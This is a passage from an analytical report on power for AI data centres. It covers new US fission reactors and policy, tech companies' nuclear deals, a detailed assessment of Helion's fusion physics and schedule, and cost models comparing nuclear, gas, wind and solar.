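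In the United States, TerraPower started site work in Wyoming in 2024 for a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and aims to finish it around 2030. Kairos Power is building a test reactor in Tennessee that won't generate electricity. Its next reactor is supposed to supply up to 50 megawatts to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, starting in 2030 under a deal with Google.

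X-energy wants to build four 80-megawatt reactors with the manufacturer Dow at a chemical plant in Texas. The reactors would use helium gas to carry heat away from fuel pebbles. The NRC issued a construction permit for a small modular plant in Texas in November 2026, very probably this one. The permit allows nuclear construction to start, but a plant permitted at the end of 2026 is unlikely to run before the early 2030s.

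### Oklo's reactor

Oklo, which Altman chaired until April 2025, is developing a 75-megawatt reactor called Aurora. Most reactors use water to carry heat away and to slow neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Aurora would use liquid sodium, which hardly slows neutrons, so engineers call this design a fast reactor.

Sodium stays liquid far above the boiling point of water, so the reactor can run hot without high pressure. If it overheats, the core expands, more neutrons escape and the chain reaction weakens without operator action. A government reactor in Idaho, Experimental Breeder Reactor II, demonstrated this in tests in the 1980s. Sodium's main drawback is that it burns in air and reacts violently with water, so leaks are dangerous.

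Aurora's design is based on a government reactor that is also the source of the first unit's fuel. That reactor ran from 1964 to 1994, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). The physics is therefore well tested, but the old reactor generated only about 20 megawatts, and the government laboratory that ran it didn't need to make a profit.

In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for a much smaller version of Aurora because the company had not supplied enough information. Oklo is now using a DOE route for test reactors for its first plant, at Idaho National Laboratory. It held a groundbreaking ceremony in September 2025, and the DOE approved its preliminary safety analysis in June 2026. The company aims to start the plant in 2028. It is also pursuing NRC licensing, which it needs for commercial operation.

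Fuel for later plants will take longer. In November 2026, Oklo (2026) announced contracts with Centrus for enough HALEU to run up to five Auroras for several years. Centrus enriches uranium in Pike County, Ohio, and should begin deliveries in 2029. The fuel is mainly for the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus that Oklo plans with Meta in southern Ohio. The contracts cover less than a third of the 16 Auroras that the campus would need, and even less if some fuel goes to Idaho.

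Meta is paying Oklo in advance for electricity, Oklo is using the money to prepay Centrus for fuel, and Centrus is using that to add enrichment capacity, as World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) also reports. Meta is thus funding new fission power in the region where OpenAI has leased a campus that would run mostly on gas.

Oklo has enough money for now. Prior reports that it had $3.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September and expects to spend at most $650 million a year, a rate at which the money would last nearly five years. But building 16 reactors at Vogtle's cost per gigawatt would take about $19 billion, so Oklo will need lenders, and they will want to see the first plant running.

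### What new policies have achieved

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They set a goal of 400 GW of American nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the current amount. They also called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030 and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

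To reach 400 GW, the country would have to add an average of 12.5 GW every year from 2027 to 2050, or more if any old plants close. It has added about 3.4 GW from new reactors since 2000. The goal reflects the government's ambition but is almost useless as a forecast.

The orders also set a much closer deadline of 4 July 2026 for at least three test reactors to reach criticality. The DOE chose 11 projects for a pilot programme and simplified its own approval process, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). The department can authorise research and demonstration reactors itself, while commercial reactors need NRC approval.

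Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas missed the pilot programme's deadline. It received permission to start up in late July, as World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reported, and reached criticality on 5 August, less than a year after groundbreaking. It was the fifth pilot reactor to do so, so the programme reached its goal of three at most a month late, which is very good for this industry.

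Even so, these reactors add almost nothing to the grid. Groves generates no electricity, because Oklo built it to test the production of radioactive materials for medicine and industry. Other pilot projects are still waiting to start up. In October, Last Energy's small reactor in Texas was only entering its final review before start-up, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026).

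The programme could matter more for the evidence it produces. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use data from government test reactors in commercial licence applications. The NRC will still judge each commercial plant's safety independently.

In December 2025, the parliament of India, where Altman gave his interview, passed the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies build and run nuclear plants, previously a state monopoly. The act also eased liability rules that had kept foreign suppliers away. India has about 9 GW of nuclear capacity and wants 100 GW by 2047, so it needs to add more than 4 GW a year. The law is too new to judge by reactors built, and a large plant started now would open in the 2030s even at China's pace.

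### What the technology companies have bought

Announcements of nuclear deals often combine output from plants that already serve other customers with output that doesn't yet exist. The table separates the two for the largest known American deals.

| Company | Plants already running | Uprates and restarts | Planned new reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.7 GW | 1.6 GW | 0.5 GW from Kairos |
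| Microsoft | None | 0.8 GW | None |
| Amazon | 1.9 GW | 0.2 GW | Up to 5 GW from X-energy by 2039 |
| Meta | 3.3 GW | 0.5 GW | 1.2 GW from Oklo, up to 2.8 GW from TerraPower |

Across the four companies, about 8 GW comes from running plants and 3 GW from uprates and restarts. The new reactors would add up to 9.5 GW, but none of them is finished.

Microsoft's only deal is the clearest example of added supply, because the Crane plant was closed. Constellation announced the 20-year agreement in 2024 and said it would restore about 835 megawatts to the grid. Meta's 20-year agreement covers 1,121 megawatts from the Clinton plant in Illinois, but most of that supply already existed. Constellation (2025) said that uprates would add only 30 megawatts.

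The Clinton plant depended on a state subsidy that expires in 2027. If it would otherwise have closed, Meta's money preserves all of its capacity. Constellation makes a similar argument about the 2.7 GW that Google is buying from its running reactors. Outsiders can't easily test this argument, because electricity prices have risen and a plant that needed a subsidy a few years ago may now be profitable without one.

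Oracle's deal is the one most closely tied to OpenAI. On 2 October 2026 Oracle committed to take some of the output of Point Beach, a Wisconsin plant whose two reactors opened in the early 1970s. World Nuclear News describes the commitment as part of Oracle's investment in Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, where Oracle is developing a data centre for OpenAI. State regulators still have to approve the deal. Oracle says it will absorb about $300 million of rising energy costs that other customers would otherwise pay, but it has announced no new nuclear capacity as part of the deal.

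### Whether the next reactors will be faster

Pessimists can cite other projects besides Vogtle. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took almost 18 years to enter regular operation, and France's Flamanville 3 took 17 years to reach the grid. In 2023 NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the planned first American small modular plant after its expected costs rose sharply and too few buyers signed up. These projects had experienced owners and government support, yet most fell years behind their early schedules.

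Parker (2026), in *NVIDIA Head of Sustainability*, makes the optimists' case. Parker acknowledges construction delays and concedes that the first megawatt of a new nuclear technology is "extraordinarily expensive", but expects costs to fall once companies have proved a design. AI companies are also rich customers willing to pay for new plants. Nvidia sells the chips that need the electricity, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful.

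Recent deals already partly support the argument about committed buyers. Google's contract let Constellation commit billions of dollars to uprates, and Meta is helping to finance a fuel supply that Oklo needs. A buyer's money can solve a shortage of customers or cash, but it can't reduce the hours needed to weld a pipe. Vogtle's owners could charge Georgia households for much of the cost, so the project had committed customers throughout, but it still fell behind schedule.

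The argument for repeated builds has stronger evidence from China than from the West. The same crews and suppliers need to move from one reactor to the next before they lose their skills. American companies instead plan to build several competing designs, each of which needs its own expensive first unit. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the United States needs to build and restart reactors as well as upgrade them.

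Vogtle is a poor guide to a second group of AP1000s. The design is now complete, and six of the reactors are running in the United States and China. A new project should avoid some of Vogtle's worst problems, so ten years is probably too long an estimate. Finishing in five would require American builders, on their first attempt after a gap, to match the speed of Chinese builders, which would be difficult. No commercial plant using Aurora or the other advanced designs has been completed, so their developers' dates deserve much less trust than Constellation's dates for uprates.

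These judgements give a rough range for the United States:

| Route | Added by the end of 2030 | Added by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Uprates | 0.5 to 1 GW | 2 to 3 GW |
| Restarts | 1.6 to 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Large new reactors | None | 0 to 4 GW |
| Small and advanced reactors | 0 to 0.5 GW | 0.5 to 3 GW |
| Total | About 2 to 4 GW | About 5 to 12 GW |

The low figure for restarts in 2030 allows for a long delay at Duane Arnold. The high figures for 2035 depend on builders starting four large reactors by 2029 and matching Zhangzhou's pace, and on nearly all the small reactors arriving on schedule.

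At a capacity factor of 90 per cent, 4 GW would generate about 32 TWh a year, compared with the 457 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to add by 2030. The 12 GW in the highest estimate for 2035 would generate about 95 TWh a year, slightly more than OpenAI's Ohio campus would use at full load.

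## What experiments and theory show about Helion's fusion plants

Helion's newest test machine has produced fusion and heated its fuel to 150 million degrees Celsius, but no published result shows any Helion machine generating more electricity than it consumes. The company expects its first power plant, Orion, to begin "initial operations" in 2028 and to reach its full 50 megawatts no earlier than 2029 or 2030. Two physics papers from 2026 give serious reasons to doubt that the design can work with the fuel Helion wants to use, though neither proves it can't.

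### How a pulse makes electricity

Fusion takes place in plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into electrons and bare nuclei, or ions. Most fusion researchers use doughnut-shaped machines that hold plasma steady with large magnets. Helion instead fires short pulses in a straight tube. Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, and Milroy, one of its scientists, set out the company's physics case in *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (2023).

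At each end of the tube, magnetic coils form a plasma ring, similar in shape to a smoke ring, at up to about 3.5 million degrees. Currents inside the ring create a magnetic field that helps hold it together. Physicists call this a field-reversed configuration (FRC). More coils, fired in sequence, push the two rings towards each other through narrowing sections of the tube. According to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, they collide in the middle at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. The rings merge, and the collision turns their motion into heat, nearly all of it in the ions.

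The central coils then raise their magnetic field sharply, which squeezes the merged plasma and heats it until some of its nuclei fuse. Fusion releases fast charged particles that add to the plasma's pressure. As the plasma expands, it pushes against the magnetic field, and the changing field drives a current in the coils. That current recharges the capacitors that stored the electricity for the pulse, so Helion needs no boiler or steam turbine.

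The plasma doesn't have to keep itself hot, because the next pulse starts afresh. Helion's *Frequently asked questions* describes the system as "non-ignition" for this reason. What matters is how much of the electricity comes back each time:

net electricity per pulse = (c × F) − (1 − r) × E

A pulse breaks even when fusion generates enough electricity to replace the energy that the capacitors send into the machine and don't get back. Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, can store 50 megajoules per pulse, about 14 kilowatt-hours. Helion claims it can recover more than 95 per cent of the electricity it puts in and convert more than 85 per cent of the plasma's energy to electricity. At exactly 95 and 85 per cent, a full pulse would lose 2.5 megajoules and would need 2.9 megajoules of fusion energy to break even, about 6 per cent of the energy put in. If only 80 per cent of the input came back,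 it would need 11.8 megajoules.

Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that this is a real advantage for Helion if it works. *Revisiting Fusion in D-³He Plasmas With Spin-Polarized Fuel* (2025), a study of a similar pulsed plant, found that the efficiency of energy recovery significantly affects the final gain. Helion says that an earlier, small-scale magnet system returned over 95 per cent of its energy for more than a million pulses. That is useful evidence about the coils and capacitors, but it doesn't show how much energy they would recover when compressing a hot plasma, which can leak or break up.

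Running Orion would also take much more fusion energy than breaking even. At one pulse a second, a 50-megawatt plant has to deliver 50 megajoules of surplus electricity per pulse. A machine with Polaris's energy store would need about 62 megajoules of fusion per pulse, 21 times the break-even amount. At ten pulses a second, it would need about 9 megajoules per pulse, but its switches would wear out faster. Helion wants switches that survive hundreds of millions of pulses. A switch that survived 300 million would last nearly ten years at one pulse a second, but less than one year at ten.

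The US Department of Commerce has proposed a $175 million award for chips to address this part of the problem. The two sides have signed a letter of intent, and another $50 million would come from private sources. The proposed award suggests that the government wants the chips made in America, but it gives little evidence of whether the plasma will perform as intended.

### Why Helion wants helium-3

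The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Neutrons carry about four-fifths of the energy from that reaction, and they don't push on a magnetic field because they have no electric charge. Without a steam turbine, Helion could recover electricity only from the remaining fifth. Polaris would then need about 15 megajoules of fusion energy per full pulse to break even, five times as much as in the earlier calculation.

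Deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, fuse into a proton and an ordinary helium nucleus. Both products carry a charge, so nearly all the energy can push on the magnetic field. Some deuterium nuclei also fuse with each other and release neutrons, but these are fewer and slower than those from tritium fuel and do less damage to the machine.

But helium-3 is much harder to fuse. Kirtley and Milroy put its power density at a twentieth of deuterium–tritium's under the same low-pressure conditions. They propose to compensate with a high beta, which is the pressure of the plasma divided by the pressure of the magnetic field around it. Fusion power rises with the square of beta, so going from 10 per cent to the 100 per cent they assume for an FRC multiplies the power by 100. They conclude that helium-3 in an FRC outperforms tritium fuel in a low-beta machine.

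That comparison pairs the better container with the fuel that needs a higher temperature to break even. In Kirtley and Milroy's own model, an FRC filled with deuterium and tritium passes break-even at about 35 million degrees, while one filled with deuterium and helium-3 needs at least 116 million. A successful test with tritium therefore can't show that the same machine would succeed with helium-3.

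Helium-3 is also extremely scarce on Earth, so Helion plans to make its own by fusing deuterium with deuterium. Half of those reactions produce helium-3 and half produce tritium, which decays into helium-3. About 5 per cent of a batch of tritium decays in the first year, and half decays within 12 years. In Kirtley and Milroy's model, a plant fuelled by deuterium alone never breaks even. They suggest that a plant dedicated to making helium-3 could run at a slight power deficit, which the generating plants would have to make up.

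### What Polaris has shown

On 13 February 2026, a week before Altman's interview in Delhi, Helion (2026) announced that its Polaris machine had become the first privately developed one to demonstrate measurable deuterium–tritium fusion. Polaris had also reached 150 million degrees, a record for a private company and ten times the temperature of the sun's core (Blum 2026, *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*). Helion's previous machine, Trenta, had reached 100 million. Public laboratories went further long ago, and the European machine JET fused deuterium and tritium in 1991.

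*How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (Hua, 2026), Helion's own account of the tests, presents the result as proof that the company is ready for high-power fusion operations. The result is good evidence that Polaris can form, merge and compress plasma at temperatures where fusion happens. But a power plant needs more than high temperature, because a small amount of plasma can be extremely hot and contain little energy, and it can cool before much of it fuses.

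For electricity, the useful measurement would compare the energy that leaves the capacitors with the energy that returns, with and without fusion. If Helion published an energy surplus that outsiders could check, it would outweigh any theoretical objection. So far the company has published very little peer-reviewed data on its plasma's performance, which Carter said makes its progress hard to assess.

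Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion had also changed its stated goal for Polaris from producing "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The second goal is far easier, since a machine that consumes 50 megajoules and turns one megajoule of fusion energy into current would meet it.

Helion says it dropped its goal of net electricity because the industry had defined the term poorly, which caused confusion. The explanation has some merit, since one company might count only the energy stored in the capacitors and another might include the pumps and cooling. But Helion could have chosen a definition and kept the goal, and the explanation is less convincing because Helion dropped the goal after missing the date.

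### Whether the plasma lasts long enough

French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated in *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026) that a reactor of Helion's type running on deuterium and helium-3 must confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Kirtley and Milroy expected Polaris to exceed 15 tesla. Helion says in *A note on FRC instabilities* that it holds each plasma for less than a millisecond, which is less than a tenth of the minimum Nicolas calculated.

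A stronger magnetic field would help because it allows a denser plasma. The time required falls roughly with the square of the field, so cutting it from 10 milliseconds to one would therefore take about 80 tesla, more than five times the field for Polaris.

Nicolas also argues that most of the magnetic energy in such a machine fills the space around the plasma and doesn't heat it. The capacitors therefore have to send out and recover a lot of energy for a little useful compression, and they lose a small share of all the energy they send out. If half the energy reached the plasma, for example, fusion would have to release about 12 per cent of the plasma's energy to cover the losses, twice the 6 per cent in the earlier calculation. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", but admitted to being on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general.

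In its published reply, as Neuhauser summarises it, Helion says its design can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than historical estimates suggest. If 99 per cent of the energy put in were recovered, fusion would have to supply only about 1.2 per cent of that input. But Helion hasn't shown such efficient recovery in a full-size machine with fusing plasma inside.

Nicolas's limit also depends on the assumption that fusion occurs at ordinary thermonuclear reaction rates, which apply when the ions have the usual spread of speeds for their temperature. Kirtley and Milroy argue that a compressed FRC contains extra fast ions, which fuse more readily. *Fundamental theory of sub-ignition heating mechanisms in thermonuclear field reversed configuration systems*, a conference abstract about Helion's machines, makes a similar claim. If that effect raised the reaction rate tenfold, as many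 fusion reactions would occur in one millisecond as would otherwise occur in ten. Kirtley and Milroy left the effect out of their calculations and said that Helion was still working on a model of it.

Another critic is John Slough, a physicist whose research gave rise to Helion and who co-founded the company but has since split with it. He told Scientific American that firing the plasma rings together so fast and compressing them would cause a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds the plasma. Kirtley replied that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have enough time to grow.

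*Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), which models the process with Helion's programme in mind, partly supports both men. It describes instabilities as a primary challenge and notes that the rings sometimes bounce off each other or merge only partly. It also reports that the modelled plasma would have an energy gain of about 2 if past measurements of how well FRCs hold their energy still apply. Those measurements come from smaller, cooler plasmas, so the gain is an extrapolation.

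### Whether the electrons stay cool

Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany and several colleagues published a formal comment on Kirtley and Milroy's paper in February 2026. They challenged the paper's assumption that the ions can stay far hotter than the electrons.

Only ions fuse, but the magnetic field has to contain the pressure of the electrons as well. Hot electrons take up room that fuel could use, and they radiate energy away. In Kirtley and Milroy's formula, at a given field and ion temperature:

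fusion power is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + electron temperature ÷ ion temperature)²

If the two temperatures are equal, the result is 1 ÷ 4. If the electrons are a tenth as hot as the ions, it is 1 ÷ 1.21, which means 3.3 times as much power. Kirtley and Milroy find that a plasma with equal temperatures must be above about 230 million degrees to release more energy than it loses. With cool electrons, the threshold falls to about 116 million. Polaris has reached 150 million degrees, so even by Helion's own model it is hot enough for helium-3 only if its electrons stay sufficiently cooler than its ions, which Lackner disputes.

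Collisions between ions and electrons even out their temperatures. Kirtley and Milroy say this takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, longer than a pulse. Lackner and his colleagues answer that, once ordinary collisions are counted, the requirements become "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggests. Helion responds that the ions need to stay hotter than the electrons only until the machine has produced fusion and recovered the energy.

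A rough calculation from textbook formulas supports Lackner. Electrons absorb heat fastest when they are cool and the plasma is dense, and Helion needs both conditions. At 25 tesla, if the ions start at 230 million degrees and the electrons a tenth as hot, the electrons would be more than half as hot as the ions within about a tenth of a millisecond. A thinner plasma would keep the temperature difference longer but produce much less fusion.

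In Helion's favor, Kirtley and Milroy report that the company has measured ions up to ten times hotter than electrons. But its best published conditions come from its Trenta prototype, at about 8 tesla. A field of 25 tesla exerts nearly ten times the pressure, so at the same temperature the plasma would be nearly ten times denser, and the ion and electron temperatures would even out nearly ten times faster.

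Nicolas's and Lackner's objections push the design in opposite directions. A longer pulse gives more time for fusion, but also more time for the electrons to warm up. A rough estimate for 25 tesla and 230 million degrees, using standard reaction rates, shows the effect of both:

| Electron temperature | Fusion energy after 1 millisecond, as a share of the plasma's energy | After 10 milliseconds |
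|---|---|---|
| Same as the ions | 0.7 per cent | 7 per cent |
| A tenth of the ions' | 3.4 per cent | 34 per cent |

Helion needs at least 6 per cent if it recovers 95 per cent of its electricity and all of the energy reaches the plasma. Neither one-millisecond case reaches 6 per cent. The case with cool electrons held for 10 milliseconds easily does, but collisions would make it impossible long before the 10 milliseconds were up. At Polaris's 15 tesla, every figure in the table would fall by nearly two-thirds.

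Much hotter ions could make the design work. At about 580 million degrees the shares would slightly more than double, reaching nearly 8 per cent for one millisecond with cool electrons. That would require nearly four times Polaris's record temperature, a much stronger magnet and electrons that stay cool for the full millisecond. A larger plasma would also leak more slowly. In the relation Kirtley and Milroy use, doubling the plasma's radius makes it last more than four times as long.

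The critics have the stronger published case on helium-3, but we don't know whether Helion has an unpublished effect or measurement that would change their calculations. Their objections apply less to deuterium and tritium, which fuse far more easily. Helion could build a plant for that fuel, but the plant would suffer more neutron damage and would probably need a conventional steam system to use most of the energy.

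### The dates and the Microsoft contract

Helion has moved its target dates several times:

| When | What Helion said |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Polaris would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024 |
| May 2023 | A plant would come online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a year |
| July 2025 | It was on track to supply Microsoft by 2028 |
| 2026 | Orion would "begin initial operations in 2028" |
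| Summer 2026 | Full power would not come before 2029 or 2030 |

Helion finished building Polaris late, at the end of 2024, the year the machine was supposed to demonstrate net electricity. Two years later, Helion still hadn't announced that Polaris had done so.

Helion's 2023 plan for Orion allowed a year to build up to full power, so 2029 was always the likely date for the plant's full 50 megawatts. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in summer 2026 that "in no universe" would Orion be running at that level in 2028. Neuhauser presents this as a retreat, but it fits the 2023 plan. More importantly, in 2026 Helion replaced a prediction on its website that Orion would start producing electricity by 2028 with the phrase "initial operations", which it doesn't define.

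Microsoft's contract may not settle whether Helion's Orion plant will produce more electricity than it uses. Helion announced the contract in May 2023 as the first power purchase agreement for fusion, with Constellation handling the sale of the power. Scientific American reports that Helion committed to open the plant by 2028 and supply 50 megawatts by 2029, with financial penalties if it doesn't deliver. According to Siebens, the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. A fusion machine could meet both requirements while drawing more power from the grid than it returned. Neuhauser couldn't establish whether the 2028 goal includes supplying electricity, and Microsoft declined to comment.

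The penalties give Helion a reason to take the date seriously, so the contract is stronger evidence than a press release. But outsiders can learn little from it about what Microsoft's engineers think of the physics, because being wrong about Helion would do Microsoft little harm. The contract is for 50 megawatts, about 6 per cent of what Microsoft has agreed to buy from the Crane fission plant.

Helion began work on its Orion plant in Malaga, Washington State, in July 2025, and in June 2026 it received building permits and state licences to handle radioactive material. It is building Orion before Polaris has demonstrated net electricity. This will save years if the physics works as expected, but if Polaris falls short, Helion may have to redesign a half-built plant.

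Outside experts have doubted the timetable from the start. MIT's *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away* (2023) reported their scepticism on the day Helion announced the Microsoft deal. When work began at Malaga, Brian Wirth of the University of Tennessee told E&E News that it was unclear whether Helion had consistently got more energy out than it put in. Carter thinks a fusion pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s, but doesn't think one company can build one alone. Nearly all of Helion's competitors aim for the 2030s or later.

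### Eight hundred machines by 2030

Under the terms reported for OpenAI's talks with Helion, Helion would need 800 machines by 2030 and 8,000 by 2035 if OpenAI's share were 12.5 per cent throughout. The 8,000 machines would have a total capacity of 400 GW, as much as the US government wants from all American fission plants by 2050.

Helion's schedule rules out the first target of 800 machines by 2031. If the first machine reaches full power in 2029, the company would have at most two years to complete the other 799, so it would have to finish more than one a day. Going from 800 to 8,000 between 2031 and 2035 would take 1,440 a year, or about four a day.

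Even if OpenAI were its only customer, Helion would have to build 100 machines by 2030 and 1,000 by 2035. Reaching the second figure would take 180 machines a year in the early 2030s, or about one every two days. Helion intends to build its generators in factories, which already make far more complicated products at far higher rates. But factories do this only once they have a working design, and a fault discovered in the first year of operation could affect hundreds of machines already on the production line.

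Making enough capacitors would also be a problem. Polaris needs enough to fill 150 shipping containers. If each commercial machine needed as many, 800 machines would need enough to fill 120,000 containers. Helion makes its own capacitors and had about 800 employees in September 2026.

A 50-megawatt machine running all year would use about 3 kilograms of helium-3 as fuel, assuming it converts 85 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity and ignoring the electricity needed to run the machine. Eight hundred machines would use roughly 2.5 tonnes a year, and 8,000 would use 25 tonnes. Because tritium decays into helium-3 so slowly, a fleet growing this fast would have to get most of its helium-3 directly from deuterium reactions, with about two reactions needed for each atom. Helion would have to build much of the capacity to breed helium-3 before the generating machines could start.

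## What cost and grid models say about nuclear, wind, solar and gas

New wind and solar farms produce the cheapest electricity in the United States, and new nuclear plants some of the most expensive. For a data centre that runs day and night, the cost of backup reduces wind and solar's price advantage over gas. But waiting for power costs an AI company far more than overpaying for it. In the most detailed recent model, a year's delay costs about as much as a decade of expensive electricity. This favours whichever power source a developer can build first, and no forecaster expects small reactors before 2030.

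### Levelised cost

Analysts usually compare power plants by levelised cost, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output. They discount both, so that a dollar or a megawatt-hour (MWh) counts for less the later it comes:

levelised cost = sum of [cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ sum of [electricity in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and investors require. *Levelized Cost of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026), from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, lists construction, maintenance, fuel, financing and how much the plant runs among the inputs.

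The investment bank Lazard publishes the best-known American figures. The July edition of Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) gives these costs before subsidies:

| Source | Levelised cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $37 to $99 |
| Solar farm | $40 to $98 |
| Wind with four-hour batteries | $49 to $140 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | $61 to $156 |
| New gas plant, efficient type | $51 to $129 |
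| New large nuclear plant | $175 to $255 |
| Small modular reactor | About $214 |
| Restarted nuclear plant | About $71 |
| Nuclear plant already running | $26 to $36 |

Almost every technology became more expensive in the past year. Lazard's average cost estimate rose by 18 per cent for solar, 15 per cent for gas and 11 per cent for onshore wind. Tariffs on imported cells also reversed the recent fall in battery costs.

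Lazard bases its nuclear cost range on one project, Vogtle. It uses the estimated cost of Vogtle's fourth reactor for the low end and that of the third for the high end. The difference between the two, about 30 per cent, comes from industry experts. Lazard's figure for small reactors is even less reliable, because it comes from the published budgets of three unfinished projects.

### How interest and delay raise the cost of nuclear power

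Suppose a one-gigawatt reactor costs $10 billion before interest and takes five years to build, with equal spending at the end of each year. At 7 per cent interest, the owner owes $11.5 billion on opening day. Repaying that over 60 years takes $819 million a year. The reactor generates about 7.9 million MWh a year at a capacity factor of 90 per cent, so construction and interest cost $104 per MWh. Fuel, staff and maintenance add $30, for a total of $134 per MWh.

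The same sum with other interest rates and a ten-year build gives:

| Interest rate | Five-year build | Ten-year build |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | $91 per MWh | $97 per MWh |
| 7 per cent | $134 per MWh | $155 per MWh |
| 10 per cent | $185 per MWh | $233 per MWh |

The builder spends the same $10 billion in every case. Real delays cost more than this, because the workers stay on the payroll.

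Interest adds much less to the cost of power from plants that are cheap or quick to build than it does to nuclear. When Lazard raises the cost of capital from 4.2 to 10 per cent, its average cost for nuclear more than doubles, from $130 to $291, while solar rises from $53 to $83 and gas from $74 to $105. Much of the argument about what nuclear power costs is therefore about who carries the risk. A government that lends at low interest can make a reactor look affordable, but taxpayers then bear the loss if the project fails.

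### Why levelised cost misleads for a data centre

Levelised cost counts a megawatt-hour at noon in June the same as one on a still night in January. A solar farm can have the lowest levelised cost in a region and still supply nothing for half the hours a data centre runs. Scientific American's *Wind and Solar Energy Are Cheaper Than Electricity from Fossil-Fuel Plants* lists J.P. Morgan analysts, MIT academics and the environmental group Clean Air Task Force among critics who say the measure leaves out the cost of backup.

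Lazard responded by adding a charge for backup. Grid operators estimate how much of each plant's capacity they can count on when the grid is most likely to run short. PJM, whose grid includes Ohio, counts on 12 per cent of a solar farm's capacity, 38 per cent of a wind farm's, 78 per cent of an efficient gas plant's and 95 per cent of a nuclear plant's. Gas scores below nuclear partly because many gas plants tend to fail together in severe cold. Lazard assumes that the owner pays for other capacity to cover the missing share:

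backup charge = (1 − share counted on) × yearly cost of backup capacity ÷ yearly output

In PJM, backup costs $66 a year for each kilowatt, and a kilowatt of solar panels generates about 1.58 MWh a year. Backup therefore adds 0.88 × $66 ÷ 1.58, or about $37 per MWh, to solar's cost of $86, for a total of $123. Wind with backup costs about $98. Across the six regions Lazard covers, solar with backup costs $92 to $135 and wind with backup costs $87 to $118, which is comparable with new gas and well below new nuclear.

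These figures still don't give the cost of running a data centre on solar power. The charge covers keeping a backup plant, usually gas-fired, on standby, but not the fuel it burns at night. Lazard warns that the totals don't represent a round-the-clock supply from a single site. One gigawatt of panels in PJM produces 0.18 GW on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need to get the other 82 per cent of its electricity elsewhere.

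Energy and capacity can be treated as separate purchases. *RECOST* (2026), a forecast by the consultancy E3, projects that wind and solar will usually be the cheaper source of energy, while batteries and gas plants are more likely to be the cheapest source of capacity. A company that wants both will often buy a mix of these sources.

### Running a data centre without the grid

Models of a data centre that makes all its own electricity avoid this problem because they have to cover every hour. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modelled one that needs up to 131 megawatts and has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, all training AI models almost constantly. They compared a grid connection, gas turbines with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries at locations across the continental United States. The off-grid systems had to meet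 the full load in 99 per cent of hours.

In sunny West Texas, the best solar design for an off-grid data centre costs $270 per MWh, far above Lazard's range for solar with batteries. Lazard's four-hour batteries move some of the afternoon's electricity into the evening, whereas an off-grid data centre needs enough panels and batteries to get through the worst cloudy spell of the year. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $210 per MWh at the Colorado site and $610 at the California one.

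That West Texas design already cuts its cost from $330 to $270 by keeping direct current throughout the site. Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so this avoids repeated conversions to and from the alternating current the grid uses.

Gas power gets cheaper as plants get larger, while the cost of solar power doesn't fall with size. In the model, power from a gas plant of 10 to 20 megawatts costs $250 to $300 per MWh, but the cost falls towards grid prices for large plants. At the Colorado site, gas power costs the same as solar at about 30 megawatts. Gas is therefore the cheaper off-grid choice for a gigawatt-scale campus in most places if time doesn't matter.

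A little gas also makes solar much cheaper. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes a campus that gets 90 per cent of its electricity from solar and 10 per cent from gas, which avoids the need for extra batteries to cover rare dark weeks. Baranko and colleagues put the cost of a similar mixture at about $109 per MWh in 2024, against $86 for gas alone. They used different prices from Newkirk and colleagues, so gas backup doesn't explain the whole gap between $109 and $270. But the mixture is a serious option for a company that wants lower emissions soon, because it burns a tenth as much gas as a gas-only system and costs about a quarter more.

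Adding wind should help too, since wind and sunshine are often weak at different times. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) cites work by Jones and colleagues in which combining renewable sources with batteries lowered a data centre's costs and improved its reliability. It also cites a planning model by Guo and colleagues that sizes wind, solar and batteries together and accounts for electricity trading with the grid. Both approaches suit a grid-connected data centre better than an isolated one, because the grid can supply power in weeks with little wind or sun.

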